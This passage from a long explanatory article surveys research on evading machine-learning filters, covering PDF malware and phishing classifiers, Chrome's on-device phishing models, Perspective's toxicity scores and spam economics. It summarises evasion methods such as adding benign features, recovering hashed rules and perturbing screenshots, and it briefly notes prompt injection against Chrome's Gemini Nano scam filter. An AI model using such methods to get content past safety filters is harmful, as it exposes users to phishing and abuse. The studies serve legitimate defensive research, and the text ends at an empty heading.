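*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) tested this on filters for malicious PDF files. Each filter learned from 500 files, using counts of about 100 keywords that describe a file's structure. The attacker could only add keywords, because removing parts of a PDF can break it. With the threshold set to give 0.5% false alarms, an attacker who knew everything about a linear filter almost always got past it by adding 5 to 10 keywords. An attacker who had only a substitute filter, trained on 100 files labelled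 by the target filter, did nearly as well.

Getting those labels took 100 queries, but the queries were hardly necessary. Biggio and colleagues got similar results when they trained the substitute on the true labels, because the target classified almost all of the files correctly. An attacker who knew the true labels could therefore predict most of the target's answers without querying it.

The attacker in this experiment had the advantage of knowing the features and the type of model, and of having the 100 files from the same collection as the target's training data. The basic attack, which follows the slope of the score downhill, was much less effective against neural networks because their score is nearly flat far from the boundary. It worked on them once Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled each file towards known legitimate ones.

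### Does a low error rate keep errors far away?

All of these searches work only if the filter misses some input close to the attacker's own. In spaces with many dimensions, even a very accurate filter can have many inputs that lie close to an error.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained a neural network to distinguish between points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1.0 and 1.3. The network made no errors on 20 million random test points. But when they searched along the inner sphere from random starting points, they found errors at an average distance of 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

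They proved that for any model on this task, whatever its design, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where μ is the error rate on the inner sphere, n is the number of dimensions, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In 500 dimensions an error rate of 1% gives a distance of 0.10, and an error rate of one in ten million gives 0.23. Making the model 100,000 times more accurate little more than doubles the distance. The reason is that nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to its equator, so a cap covering even 1% of the surface reaches almost that far. *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) gives a more general bound in which the distance grows only with the square root of log(1/μ).

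*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar pattern in real image classifiers. The researchers added random noise of standard deviation σ to every value in an image and measured the error rate μ. For a linear model, the nearest error is then at distance −σΦ⁻¹(μ) from the original image. If σ is 0.1 and the error rate is 1%, that distance is 0.23. A typical noisy version of a small colour image with 3,072 values is 5.54 from the original, more than 20 times as far. The neural networks they tested had errors at roughly the distances this formula predicts.

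These results don't carry over directly to text. The proofs need an exact description of how the inputs are distributed, such as uniform points on a sphere or Gaussian noise, and nobody has one for email. Text also can't be changed by invisibly small amounts, as every pixel of an image can. The smallest change to a message is a character or a word, which may spoil the meaning. Even if a nearby error exists, an attacker may not be able to find it easily. Gilmer and colleagues used full access to the network to find theirs.

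On the other hand, spammers and phishers don't have to keep their changes small. They can add hundreds of words or rewrite a page's entire source code, as long as the victim sees what the attacker intends.

### Seventy evasions in 320 queries

CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021) describes the rules and results of a public contest held that year to evade a phishing detector. The security company gave contestants ten phishing pages and seven versions of the detector, which examined a page's HTML source. Contestants had to alter the source so that the page looked the same in a browser but the detector put the probability of phishing below 0.1. They earned one point each time a page got past a version, for a maximum of 70, and ties went to the contestant who had used fewer queries.

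| Rank | Points | Queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70 | 320 |
| 2 | 70 | 343 |
| 3 | 70 | 608 |
| 4 | 70 | 9,982 |
| 5 | 48 | 301 |
| 9 (last) | 3 | 110,222 |

Submitting a full solution alone took 70 queries, so the winning team, from the security company Kaspersky, used at most 250 for everything else. CUJO AI's own testers had needed about 5,000 queries, even with some knowledge of the system's internals.

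The winning team encoded each phishing page as a string of characters, mixed in text from the Bible to make the mix of characters look natural, and added a script that rebuilt the page in the browser. Ryan Reeves, who came third, tried popular websites from a list until he found that Adobe's home page got past all seven versions, then hid the phishing pages inside its code. Both tricks worked on every page. CUJO AI had expected a trick to work on all of the pages or none, so it had made the later versions harder by limiting how much extreme values of more and more features could affect the result. Since the seven versions were variations on one model, 70 points represent far fewer than 70 separate discoveries.

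The last-placed contestant used 344 times as many queries as the winners and scored 3 points, so it is hard to judge an attack by its number of queries without knowing the method used. The contest was also easier for attackers than real use in one respect, because a blocked query could hurt a contestant only in a tie.

### When blocked queries cost more

On a social network, uploading a harmless picture is nearly free, while a picture that the filter blocks can lead to a suspended account. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, therefore count the cost of an attack as

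cost = (all queries × base cost) + (blocked queries × extra cost of a block)

Researchers found that at least half of the queries in existing attacks on image classifiers are blocked. RayS, one of the attacks that need the fewest queries, typically used 328, of which 244 were blocked.

The title refers to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which one can drop an egg without breaking it. With a single egg, the only safe way is to go up one floor at a time. An attacker can likewise start from a passing input and move towards the forbidden one in small steps until the filter blocks. With two eggs, one can climb in large steps until the first breaks, then search the last interval in small steps. For a line divided into 10,000 steps, the choices are roughly these:

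| Search | Blocked queries | Total queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Halving | about 7 | 14 |
| Large steps, then small | 2 | up to 200 |
| Small steps only | 1 | up to 10,000 |

Debenedetti and colleagues rebuilt the RayS attack along these lines and tried both versions on a commercial detector of nude and sexual images. The original needed 225 queries, 172 of them blocked, to reach a level of distortion that was visible but left the content recognisable. The new version reached the same level with 311 queries, 79 of them blocked. They estimate that the attacker would need 12 accounts instead of 25 under rules like Meta's, which restrict an account for a day after seven violations. Attacks prepared entirely on a substitute model avoid blocked test queries, but they succeed less often because they are not tailored to the target.

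An attacker who tries to avoid blocked queries can end up needing more accounts. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) give the example of X, which allows 2,400 posts a day, in *Rewriting the Budget*. If X suspends an account after ten violations, an attack with half its posts blocked loses the account after about 20 posts. But one of Debenedetti and colleagues' cautious attacks makes about a million passing queries for every 100 that are blocked. The blocked queries would use up 10 accounts, while the passing queries would require about 400 if the attacker opened a new account each time one reached its daily limit.

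Salmani and colleagues instead adjust the search to the penalty for being blocked. If a blocked query carries c times the penalty of a passing one, the attacker tests a point 1/(c + 1) of the way from the passing end of the interval. This is ordinary halving when c = 1. When c = 9, the attacker moves a tenth of the way, and as c grows, the search approaches moving one small step at a time. At c = 1,000, the total penalty from halving is about 2.5 times that of this method. Their experiments, too, were on images, and they expect the method to be hard to adapt to language models because text is discrete.

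Even the reduced number of queries may be enough to expose an attacker on a closely watched system. According to *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critique of research on evasion attacks, a few hundred blocked queries are plenty to alert a defender.

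## Why do rare errors matter so much?

A filter with a tiny error rate can still do badly for three reasons, which people often confuse. Harmful inputs can be so rare that most of what the filter blocks is legitimate. Senders can produce so many messages that even a tiny error rate results in many errors. And one miss can do more damage than a million other misses.

### When attacks are scarce

Suppose a filter checks a million web pages, of which 1,000 are phishing pages, which imitate a real site to steal passwords. The filter catches 90% of the phishing pages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the legitimate pages.

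| | Phishing | Legitimate | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocked | 900 | 999 | 1,899 |
| Passed | 100 | 998,001 | 998,101 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a blocked page really is phishing:

P(phishing | blocked) = (0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.001) = 0.47

So the precision is 47%, which means more than half of the blocked pages are legitimate. The accuracy is 99.89%, slightly below the 99.9% that a filter would score by blocking nothing.

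Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all traffic that is harmful. In the mailbox that Cormack and Lynam studied, 82% of the messages were spam, and Bogofilter's precision at its default threshold was 99.98%. If only one message in a thousand were spam, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of about 55%.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, calculated how the rarity of attacks affects programs that search a network's logs for signs of a break-in. He imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations that logs a million records and suffers two intrusions a day. If ten records make up one event, two of the day's 100,000 events are intrusions. The figures in the table are calculated using Bayes' rule.

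| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Real share of alarms, if the system detects every intrusion | Real share of alarms, if it detects 70% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% |

The share of alarms that are real depends mainly on the false-alarm rate, because there are 50,000 harmless events for every intrusion. Detecting every intrusion instead of 70% of them makes little difference. Axelsson thought a security officer would soon learn to ignore the alarms if half of them were false. He knew of no experiments on this in computer security, so he relied on studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and large ships, which suggested that even 50% was more than people would tolerate. He concluded that the system needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 harmless events.

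When he compared this requirement with published test results, every detector that looked for unusual behaviour had a false-alarm rate at least ten times too high. A few other systems came close to meeting it. He acknowledged that his inputs were assumptions. A site with more intrusions could tolerate more false alarms, but the share of harmful events would have to be much higher to change the conclusion.

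Operators can get fewer false alarms by raising the threshold, at the price of more misses, as with Bogofilter. How many more depends on how the scores overlap. As an illustration, suppose that the scores of phishing pages and of legitimate pages in the first example follow two bell curves of the same width. Raising the threshold then has this effect:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Phishing pages missed | Precision | Accuracy |
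| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 999 | 100 | 47% | 99.89% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 257 | 88% | 99.96% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 457 | 98% | 99.95% |

In the second row, the filter misses 26% of phishing pages, up from 10% in the first, so an attacker who tries pages at random needs about four attempts to get one through instead of ten. Most operators would still prefer the second row, because precision and accuracy are higher and owners of legitimate pages make 900 fewer complaints.

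The misses are also easy to overlook. In the second row, about 0.03% of the pages that pass are phishing pages, but the figure would be only 0.1% with no filter. If attacks are rare, even a poor detector is nearly always right when it raises no alarm. Axelsson calls this the base-rate fallacy in reverse.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes a way to soften the trade-off. Under its "waiting-time policies", a company doesn't act on every alarm. This could work against an intruder who stays in a network for days and keeps setting off alarms. It helps a mail filter less, because the filter usually has to classify each message when it arrives.

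### 350 million messages and 28 sales

Spammers rely on volume to make up for a low success rate. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) is a study of what share of spam leads to a sale. Spammers don't publish their sales figures, so the researchers took over part of a real spam operation that ran on the Storm botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

Storm had three layers. A few master servers, probably under the operators' direct control, issued the orders. Worker machines sent the spam, and proxy machines carried messages between the two. The researchers infected eight machines of their own, which became proxies, and rewrote the orders that passed through them. The workers then sent the same spam to the same people, but the links led to the researchers' websites.

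One campaign advertised an online pharmacy. The researchers copied the pharmacy's site, let visitors fill a shopping cart, and returned an error page when they tried to check out. They counted each visit to the checkout as a sale. Every link had its own identifier, which helped them exclude visits by crawlers, the programs that security companies and researchers use to inspect advertised sites. Another campaign's messages claimed that a friend had sent an electronic postcard, which the recipient needed a program to view. The researchers replaced Storm's program, which infected the computer, with one that only reported that someone had run it.

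| | Pharmacy | Postcard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Messages that workers had orders to send | 347.6 million | 83.7 million |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million | 21.1 million |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 3,827 |
| Attempted purchases, or programs run | 28 | 316 |

Mail servers accepted only about a quarter of the messages. Some addresses didn't exist, and many servers refused mail from blacklisted machines. Of the workers that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on one widely used blacklist at some point. For those not already on it when they received their orders, the median time to being listed was an hour and a half.

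Kanich and colleagues could not count how many messages reached an inbox, because they didn't know which filters all the recipients had, but they added their own test accounts to the workers' address lists. At Gmail, 0.00683% of the pharmacy messages reached the inbox, or about 1 in 14,600. At Yahoo it was 0.00173%, and at Hotmail none got through. A commercial filter in the researchers' own department, set slightly more permissively than the default, let through 0.131%, or about 1 in 760. They warned against ranking the services by these figures, which come from one spam operation over a short period.

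About 3.2% of the addresses on the lists were at Gmail, so Storm sent roughly 11 million pharmacy messages there, and at the test accounts' rate about 750 of them reached an inbox. The same calculation gives about 300 for Yahoo, for a total of about 1,050 messages in the inboxes of the three big services. The pharmacy got 10,522 visits, so unless a lot of people click on links in their spam folders, most of the visitors must have had weaker filters. Kanich and colleagues found many small mail domains that seemed to have no effective protection, and these made up a significant part of the mail, so a spammer who writes to everybody doesn't need to beat the best filter.

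### What 28 sales are worth

The average attempted purchase was close to $100, and the total came to $2,731.88 over 26 days. The researchers estimated that they had handled about 1.5% of Storm's workers. At that scale, the whole botnet's pharmacy campaign would have brought in about $7,000 a day, or $9,500 on days when it was active. A year of continuous spamming at the higher rate would yield about $3.5 million.

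This estimate is shaky. Nobody completed a purchase, so the researchers couldn't know how many of the 28 people would have paid. With a count this small, chance alone could easily have made it 20 or 40. Kanich and colleagues called it dangerous to assume that such a small sample is representative over time, and cautioned strongly against applying their rates to other campaigns.

The revenue also overstates the spammer's profit. Pharmacies of this kind typically paid the spammer a commission of 40% to 50%, or around $50 per sale. Hiring someone to send spam reportedly cost a little under $80 per million messages. At that price, a spammer needs a sale for about every 625,000 messages to break even, and Storm got one for every 12.4 million. Delivery at retail prices would have cost about twenty times what the campaign earned in commission. Because the campaign continued, the researchers suspected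 that Storm's operators were advertising the pharmacy themselves and paid no one for delivery. The two campaigns had nearly identical distributions of target addresses, which supports this.

A better filter can put spammers with thin profit margins out of business by blocking more of their messages. But a spammer whose messages cost almost nothing to send can make up for a halved pass rate by sending twice as many. According to Kanich and colleagues, content filters had already pushed spammers to send more, and one estimate at the time put the total at over 120 billion spam messages a day.

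The postcard campaign could also add each victim's computer to the botnet. The researchers estimated that campaigns of this type could add between 3,500 and 8,500 machines a day. The postcards that filters missed therefore helped supply machines for the next round of attempts.

### What providers' block rates leave out

Large mail providers now report much better rates than the filters of 2003 achieved, for far more mail. According to Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*, Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, including nearly 10 million spam messages a minute, or about 14 billion a day. Google repeated the 99.9% figure for phishing and malware in 2025, according to Deccan Herald's *Gmail is well protected, claims of security vulnerabilities are baseless*. Gmail blocks 100 million phishing attempts a day, according to Ramírez (2026) in *Gmail bloquea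 100 millones de intentos de phishing diarios*. If it blocked exactly 99.9% of phishing attempts, about 100,000 more would reach users every day. Google reports a rate above 99.9%, so the real number may be well below that.

Microsoft screened 5 billion emails a day for malware and phishing in 2025, according to its *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025). It detected 8.3 billion phishing emails in the first quarter of 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and 7.6 billion in the second, according to Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026). Redmondmag's *New Email Security Transparency Dashboard for Office 365 Defender* (2025) reports a miss rate of 0.003% for malicious email across Microsoft's customers and a 0.001% rate of wrongly blocking clean email.

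The number of misses behind a rate like 0.003% depends on what the rate is a share of. At Microsoft's volume in spring 2026, it would mean about 2,500 missed phishing messages a day if it is a share of malicious email, and about 150,000 if it is a share of all the email Microsoft screens. *Seeing the Full Picture* (2026), from the security company Proofpoint, gives the company's own filter a detection rate of 99.999%, which is one miss in 100,000 threats, and also a rate of about one miss in 5 million messages. The second rate looks fifty times better, but both can describe the same misses if 2% of the messages are threats.

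Providers can also count only the misses they discover. In its comparisons with rival products, Microsoft (2026) counts a threat as missed if the product did not detect it before delivery, but someone or something still has to recognise the message as a threat later. If a message fools the filter and nobody reports it, it goes into the statistics as legitimate mail.

A second filter catches some of these. Proofpoint analysed 696 trial deployments in which its filter and Microsoft's handled the same mail. In the median deployment, 27.1% of the threats that Proofpoint blocked had got past Microsoft. Proofpoint competes with Microsoft and chose what to publish, and its figure covers only threats that Proofpoint itself caught. Even so, the figure is about 9,000 times the 0.003% that Redmondmag reports, and bias alone can't explain so large a gap. Part of the gap probably comes from what is counted.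 Proofpoint counted distinct threats, while a rate per message counts every copy, so a campaign with a million copies counts a million times. Proofpoint itself warns that some companies count messages and others count links or attachments.

Many providers also remove messages after delivery. Microsoft reports that its own product makes about 96% of these removals of malicious messages in mailboxes that also have a second company's filter. That figure doesn't measure how many malicious messages stayed in the inbox, or how many people read the others before they were removed. By Proofpoint's count, Microsoft took a median of 41.7 minutes to detect threats that Proofpoint had already blocked.

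An average block rate, like test accuracy, can hide one attacker's success. If a filter blocks 999,000 messages from careless senders and passes all 1,000 from an attacker who has studied it, the block rate is still 99.9%. A block rate weighted by volume mostly measures how well the filter handles the highest-volume senders.

### When one success does most of the damage

Some of the costliest messages barely affect these totals. In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as an executive, a colleague or a supplier and asks for a payment or confidential information. Microsoft counted nearly 9 million such attacks in April 2026, 3.4 million in May and 3.9 million in June, which together equal about 0.2% of the number of phishing messages it detected that quarter. A filter that caught all the phishing and none of these attacks would still block 99.8% of the combined total.

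They are also hard to recognise. Around 90% of the opening messages contained only generic text, such as a question asking whether the recipient was at their desk. The attacker asks for money after the victim replies.

On 1 June 2026, Microsoft saw one sender email more than 67,000 people at more than 42,000 organisations in under three hours. Some messages appeared to come from a company's chief executive, asking for their salary to be paid into a new bank account. The messages contained no malicious link or attachment, and they passed the standard checks that a message comes from the domain it names. Each carried a web bug, so the sender could follow up first with the people who opened it. If a filter had missed only 0.1% of these messages, 67 people would still have received one, and a single changed bank account may be enough to pay for the whole campaign.

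The expected loss from an attack is

expected loss = N × p × H

where N is the number of attempts, p is the share that pass the filter, and H is the average harm done by each message that passes, including the many that people ignore. For several kinds of attack, one adds up the separate products. The figures below are invented, but they show what can happen when H varies a lot:

| Attack | Attempts | Pass rate | Messages that pass | Harm per pass | Expected loss |
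| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bulk spam | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | $0.10 | $100 |
| Password phishing | 10,000 | 1% | 100 | $50 | $5,000 |
| Payroll fraud | 100 | 20% | 20 | $1,000 | $20,000 |

The average miss rate is 0.111%, and 80% of the loss comes from 20 messages. Halving the misses on bulk spam would lower the average to 0.061% and save $50. Halving the misses on payroll fraud would save $10,000 but lower the average only to 0.110%. A team that judges its work by the average miss rate would work on bulk spam, even though reducing payroll fraud would save far more money.

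### When a success can be reused

Under the formula, a filter with a tenth of the misses cuts losses to a tenth only if p stays the same. An attacker who reuses a successful message raises p.

Suppose that an attacker sends random variants until one passes, which takes 1/p messages on average, and then sends m copies of that variant before the defenders learn to block it. If a share q of the copies pass, and the attacker then starts again with a new search, the pass rate over many rounds is

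(1 + qm) / (1/p + m)

With q at 90%, this gives:

| Copies sent before the defenders react | Pass rate if the filter misses 0.1% of variants | Pass rate if it misses 0.01% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 45% | 8.2% |
| 10,000 | 82% | 45% |
| 100,000 | 89% | 82% |

On a fixed sample of variants, the second of these two filters lets through a tenth as much as the first. But against an attacker who sends 10,000 copies of each variant that gets through, it lets through a little over half as much. At 100,000 copies, the two filters let through nearly the same amount, because the attacker uses such a small share of the messages to search for variants that work.

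The model is crude because it assumes that the attacker can tell which messages passed and that every success is equally reusable. Real filters may quickly detect 10,000 similar messages, which is one reason Storm's workers generated a different text for each recipient. But the table also shows that defenders can reduce the loss by reacting sooner. With the first filter, reacting after 1,000 copies instead of 10,000 lowers the pass rate from 82% to 45%, the same reduction they would get by making the filter ten times more accurate.

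## Have widely used filters with good test results been beaten by people who studied them?

Researchers have beaten widely used filters, at least in experiments. Google's filter for phishing pages did very well in the company's own tests, but three teams of researchers who had the filter's code altered real phishing pages so that the copy built into the Chrome browser let every one through. Researchers also beat Perspective, a Google service that scores online comments for toxicity, in the month it launched. They had access only to its scores, and they lowered the scores of toxic comments by adding small misspellings.

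### Google's filter in Google's tests

Whittaker, Ryner and Nazif (2010), in *Large-Scale Automatic Classification of Phishing Pages*, described the system that had maintained Google's blocklist of known phishing pages since November 2008. Chrome, Firefox and Safari used the blocklist to warn their users. The system collected about five million web addresses a day from spam sent to Gmail users, and about a thousand more from user reports. It scored pages by logistic regression, the method behind Lowd and Meek's maximum entropy filter. The features included the words on the page and in its address, whether the page asked for a password, where its server was, and the site's reputation.

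Google retrained the filter every day on about ten million pages from the previous three months. A new model went into use only if its precision and recall in testing were above 90%. For the published evaluation, Whittaker and colleagues trained a model on data up to mid-July 2009 and tested it on pages from the first two weeks of August:

| | Phishing | Legitimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blocked | 15,585 | 166 |
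| Passed | 1,382 | 1,498,943 |

Several weeks after training, the filter still caught 91.9% of the phishing pages and blocked only 0.011% of the legitimate ones. Its overall accuracy was 99.9%.

Nobody could label millions of pages by hand, so Google used its own blocklist as the correct labels and counted every other page as legitimate, including phishing pages that nobody had caught or reported. Google waited ten days for corrections before scoring the August pages. Recall on those pages was 3 percentage points lower than in cross-validation on the older data. Whittaker and colleagues attributed this to the corrections, most of which added phishing pages that the blocklist had missed.

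They expected phishers to try to evade the filter, but believed the possible attacks were "either limited or expensive". A phishing page has to look like the site it imitates and ask the victim to do something, and a program can detect both. A phisher could try to make a page look reputable by raising its PageRank, Google's link-based measure of a page's importance, but that takes a significant investment. If a page did get past the filter, its victims would report it, so the phisher would only gain time.

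A phisher may need only time. Whittaker and colleagues wrote that phishing pages stayed up about three days on average, and that most lasted less than a day. According to Google's *Browse safely with real-time protection on Chrome*, the average malicious site now exists for less than 10 minutes.

### The copy in the browser

A blocklist can contain only pages that Google has already found, and a phisher can show Google's crawler a harmless page while showing victims the phishing page. A filter inside the browser avoids both problems because it examines the page the user sees. Google therefore built a local version of its filter into Chrome to catch phishing pages that weren't yet on the list.

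The drawback is that attackers also get a copy of the filter. *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (Liang, Su and colleagues, 2016) tested how much an attacker could learn from it. The researchers had full access because Chromium, the development version of Chrome, is open source. The filter had 2,130 weighted scoring rules, nearly all of which used one to four features of the page. Google had disguised the 1,009 features with a hash function, which turns text into a code that can't be converted back. But anyone can hash a guess and compare the codes, and many of the features were ordinary words or parts of web addresses. After about a day of computing, the researchers had recovered 1,807 rules completely (84.8%) and 196 in part.

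They then tested two kinds of change on 100 recent phishing pages from PhishTank, a public list maintained by volunteers. One was to add features with negative weights, which is a good-word attack by someone who can read the weights. The other was to remove features with positive weights. Either change got all 100 pages past the latest version of Chrome. A fake Chase Bank login page originally scored 0.9986 on a scale from 0 to 1, with the threshold at 0.5. Adding six terms lowered its score to 0.2784. On the logarithmic scale used earlier for spam, where the threshold is now 0, the score fell from 6.57 to −0.95.

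Lowd and Meek's First-N procedure needed about 4,000 test messages to find good words for a filter of this type, but Liang and colleagues needed none. The browser copy also left out PageRank, which Google had counted on in 2010 as an expensive obstacle for phishers. It used only the page's address, structure and words, which a phisher can largely choose.

Shipping a filter to users' devices also weakens other protections. An attacker can test as many drafts of a page as they like on a private copy, without the operator noticing or closing an account. Once a page passes there, it will pass in every browser that has the same model. Frequent retraining helps less than it would on a server, because Chrome regularly downloads the new model and the attacker can get it the same way.

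### Attackers who know less

Lei, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Advanced Evasion Attacks and Mitigations on Practical ML-Based Phishing Website Classifiers*, asked whether an attacker needs to know so much, and whether the altered page can look and work exactly as before. They ran 3,000 phishing sites from PhishTank through Chromium's filter, which detected only 305, or about 10%, compared with 92% in Google's 2009 evaluation. The sample, year and filter version all differed, so this doesn't prove Google's figure wrong, but that figure is clearly a poor guide to how the browser copy performs.

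Lei and colleagues attacked the filter with the 305 detected pages, assuming three levels of knowledge about the filter. They also tried some of the altered pages on TrafficLight, a browser add-on from the security company Bitdefender that had detected 32 of the 305 original pages. TrafficLight does part of its checking on Bitdefender's servers, and the researchers knew nothing about how it worked.

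| What the attacker knew about Google's filter | Features changed per page | Got past Google's filter | Got past TrafficLight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules and weights | 1.7 | 305 of 305 | 0 of 32 |
| Rules only | 6.9 | 305 of 305 | 16 of 32 |
| Scores only | 7.5 | 305 of 305 | 26 of 32 |

The second column gives the average for the 131 pages that originally scored between 0.9 and 1. For seven of these, the attacker who knew only the scores also had to add at least 543 elements to the page. Otherwise the attacks took less than a second per page on average, and screenshots of the pages before and after were identical. Knowing the weights saved the attacker work but wasn't necessary.

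Even the least informed of these attackers could see the score, which a phisher without the code could not. Chrome doesn't display it, so Lei and colleagues added an instruction to Chromium that printed it.

The best-informed attack did worst against TrafficLight. It made one or two changes tailored to Google's rules, which apparently had no effect on TrafficLight. The attack that used only scores changed more of the page, and Lei and colleagues suspect that TrafficLight looks at similar features. The percentages are rough because there were only 32 pages, but 26 of them got past TrafficLight, which had not been used to prepare the attack.

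The same study compares two filters with identical results on a static test. Lei and colleagues switched off some rules with negative weights that overlapped with other rules. This didn't change how the filter classified any of the 305 phishing pages or 15,000 legitimate pages. But on a separate set of pages built to be hard to disguise, an attacker who saw only scores needed an average of 3,015 changes, up from 1,332, for pages that started with scores above 0.9. For pages that started just over the threshold, the average rose only from 212 to 221.

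They also built a defence that compares each new page with recently detected phishing pages. It recognised all 915 altered pages, three made from each original. The defence works only if the filter has already caught the original, so it would not stop a phisher who disguises a page before first using it.

### A neural network instead of rules

Liang and colleagues had suggested replacing the rules with a deep neural network. They thought even an attacker with the complete model could not work out which changes to a page would alter the result. Chrome later added such a network but kept the rules, and three of these researchers helped defeat it.

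Miao, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles*, studied a version of Chrome that checked pages with the blocklist, then the older rule-based filter, and then a network with 55 hidden layers that examined a small screenshot of the page. The researchers again had full access to the code, and extracted the network from a running browser. They collected 135 phishing pages that the network detected, most of which imitated login pages from companies such as Microsoft, Netflix and Facebook. After slight changes to how the pages looked, all 135 got past the network. Twenty of them also had to get past the older filter, and the method from 2016 still worked on it. Preparing a page took 10.7 minutes on average on a computer without a graphics processor.

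The proposed fix failed because an attacker can fool a network without understanding it. Anyone who has the model can calculate how changing each pixel would affect its score, then alter the image accordingly. Biggio and colleagues had used the same method against PDF filters ten years earlier.

To test whether people would notice the changes, Miao and colleagues showed 23 computer science students original and altered pages, each for five seconds. The students correctly pointed out an alteration in 34.0% of the altered pages and wrongly reported alterations in 33.1% of the originals. They knew that some pages might be altered, so ordinary users would probably notice even less.

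Two simple defences detected most of the altered pages that the network had missed. When the researchers retrained the network on 50 of these pages, it detected all of the other 85. Smoothing the screenshots to remove small irregularities let the original network detect 92 of the 135. But as in Lowd and Meek's retraining experiment, nobody ran the attack again on the retrained filter. Miao and colleagues also did not report how often either defence flagged legitimate sites, and they expected attackers to find new methods.

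### What the altered pages did not have to get past

All three teams altered the pages themselves and tested them on their own equipment, not on real victims. The experiments therefore show what a skilled attacker could do, but don't show what phishers were doing. Miao and colleagues had to change Chromium's code before testing because the browser doesn't check pages at local addresses.

The filter in the browser is also only one layer of Google's protection. If a page passes it but the page's address turns up in Gmail's spam or a user reports it, a filter on Google's servers examines the page and can add it to the blocklist. The server filter uses information about the site's hosting and reputation that is harder to fake. By 2023, the older browser filter reported suspicious pages to Google, and Chrome blocked them only if Google confirmed the suspicion. This second check prevents false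 alarms, but it can't catch a page that the browser never reports.

Chrome's Standard Protection used to compare pages with a list on the user's device, which Google updated every 30 to 60 minutes. Google has since moved the check to its servers and runs it in real time, which matters if the average malicious site is gone within 10 minutes.

In May 2025, *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome* (Bawa, Lim and Lu, 2025) announced that Google's Chrome 137 would also filter pages with Gemini Nano, a small language model that runs on the user's computer. The first target was fake virus warnings that urge the user to pay for help. If a page shows certain signs of such a scam, the model reads it and extracts information such as the page's purpose. Google's servers then classify the page using this information and other data about the site. Google wanted the model on the device because many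 scam sites disappear before a crawler can visit them, and some show crawlers a different page from the one users see.

Only users who have chosen Enhanced Protection send this information to Google, though others benefit when Google adds a site to the blocklist. According to Google's *How we’re using AI to combat the latest scams*, Enhanced Protection keeps users twice as safe from phishing and other scams as Standard Protection.

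The 100% success rates from the three studies don't apply to this design, because an attacker who has the language model still lacks the part on the server that makes the decision. But attackers can still study the part on the device, and Bawa and colleagues mention two weaknesses that Google was working on. One is prompt injection, where text on the page gives the model instructions, and the other is what they call "timing bypass".

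### Perspective's scores on request

Perspective API is a service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. A website sends it a comment, and it returns a score for how "toxic" the comment is, which roughly means rude enough to make people leave a discussion. Websites can use the score to block comments or to choose which ones a human moderator should read. According to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), the service processed 500 million requests a day at its peak, and its users included the *New York Times* and Vox Media.

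When Jigsaw launched Perspective in February 2017, a public demonstration page let anyone type in a phrase and see its toxicity score. Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) had access only to this page for the tests in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*. They took nine abusive phrases from the page's examples and tried small misspellings, extra spaces and punctuation marks in the abusive words until the scores dropped. They also tested harmless versions of the phrases, mostly made by adding "not", as in "they are not stupid". The averages here are calculated from their nine results.

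| Version of the phrase | Average toxicity score | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 85% | 79–91% |
| Abusive word disguised | 14% | 2–20% |
| Meaning reversed | 76% | 65–84% |

With a threshold anywhere between 20% and 65%, a website would have published all nine disguised insults and blocked all nine harmless phrases.

Random misspellings were less effective, so the attacker needed the filter's scores to find good ones. But a misspelling that worked in one phrase usually worked in others, so the attacker could build a dictionary of them and stop testing.

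The demonstration by Hosseini and colleagues was small. They picked the phrases and the changes by hand and didn't count their attempts, so the results don't show how often such changes would work on abusive comments in general.

A year later, in a larger study titled *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) rebuilt seven hate speech filters from published research and attacked them by automatically inserting typos, adding or removing spaces, and appending harmless words. Combining two of these changes made the filters that work with whole words useless, seriously weakened those that work with single characters, and significantly lowered Perspective's performance. Training the filters on altered messages helped only partly.

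Gröndahl and colleagues found that even before any attack, the six of the seven filters that sort messages into two classes did much worse on messages from collections they weren't trained on. The filters' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and are 1 for a perfect filter, were between 0.70 and 0.86 on test messages from the collection they were trained on, and between 0.11 and 0.51 on messages from other collections.

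### How Google responded

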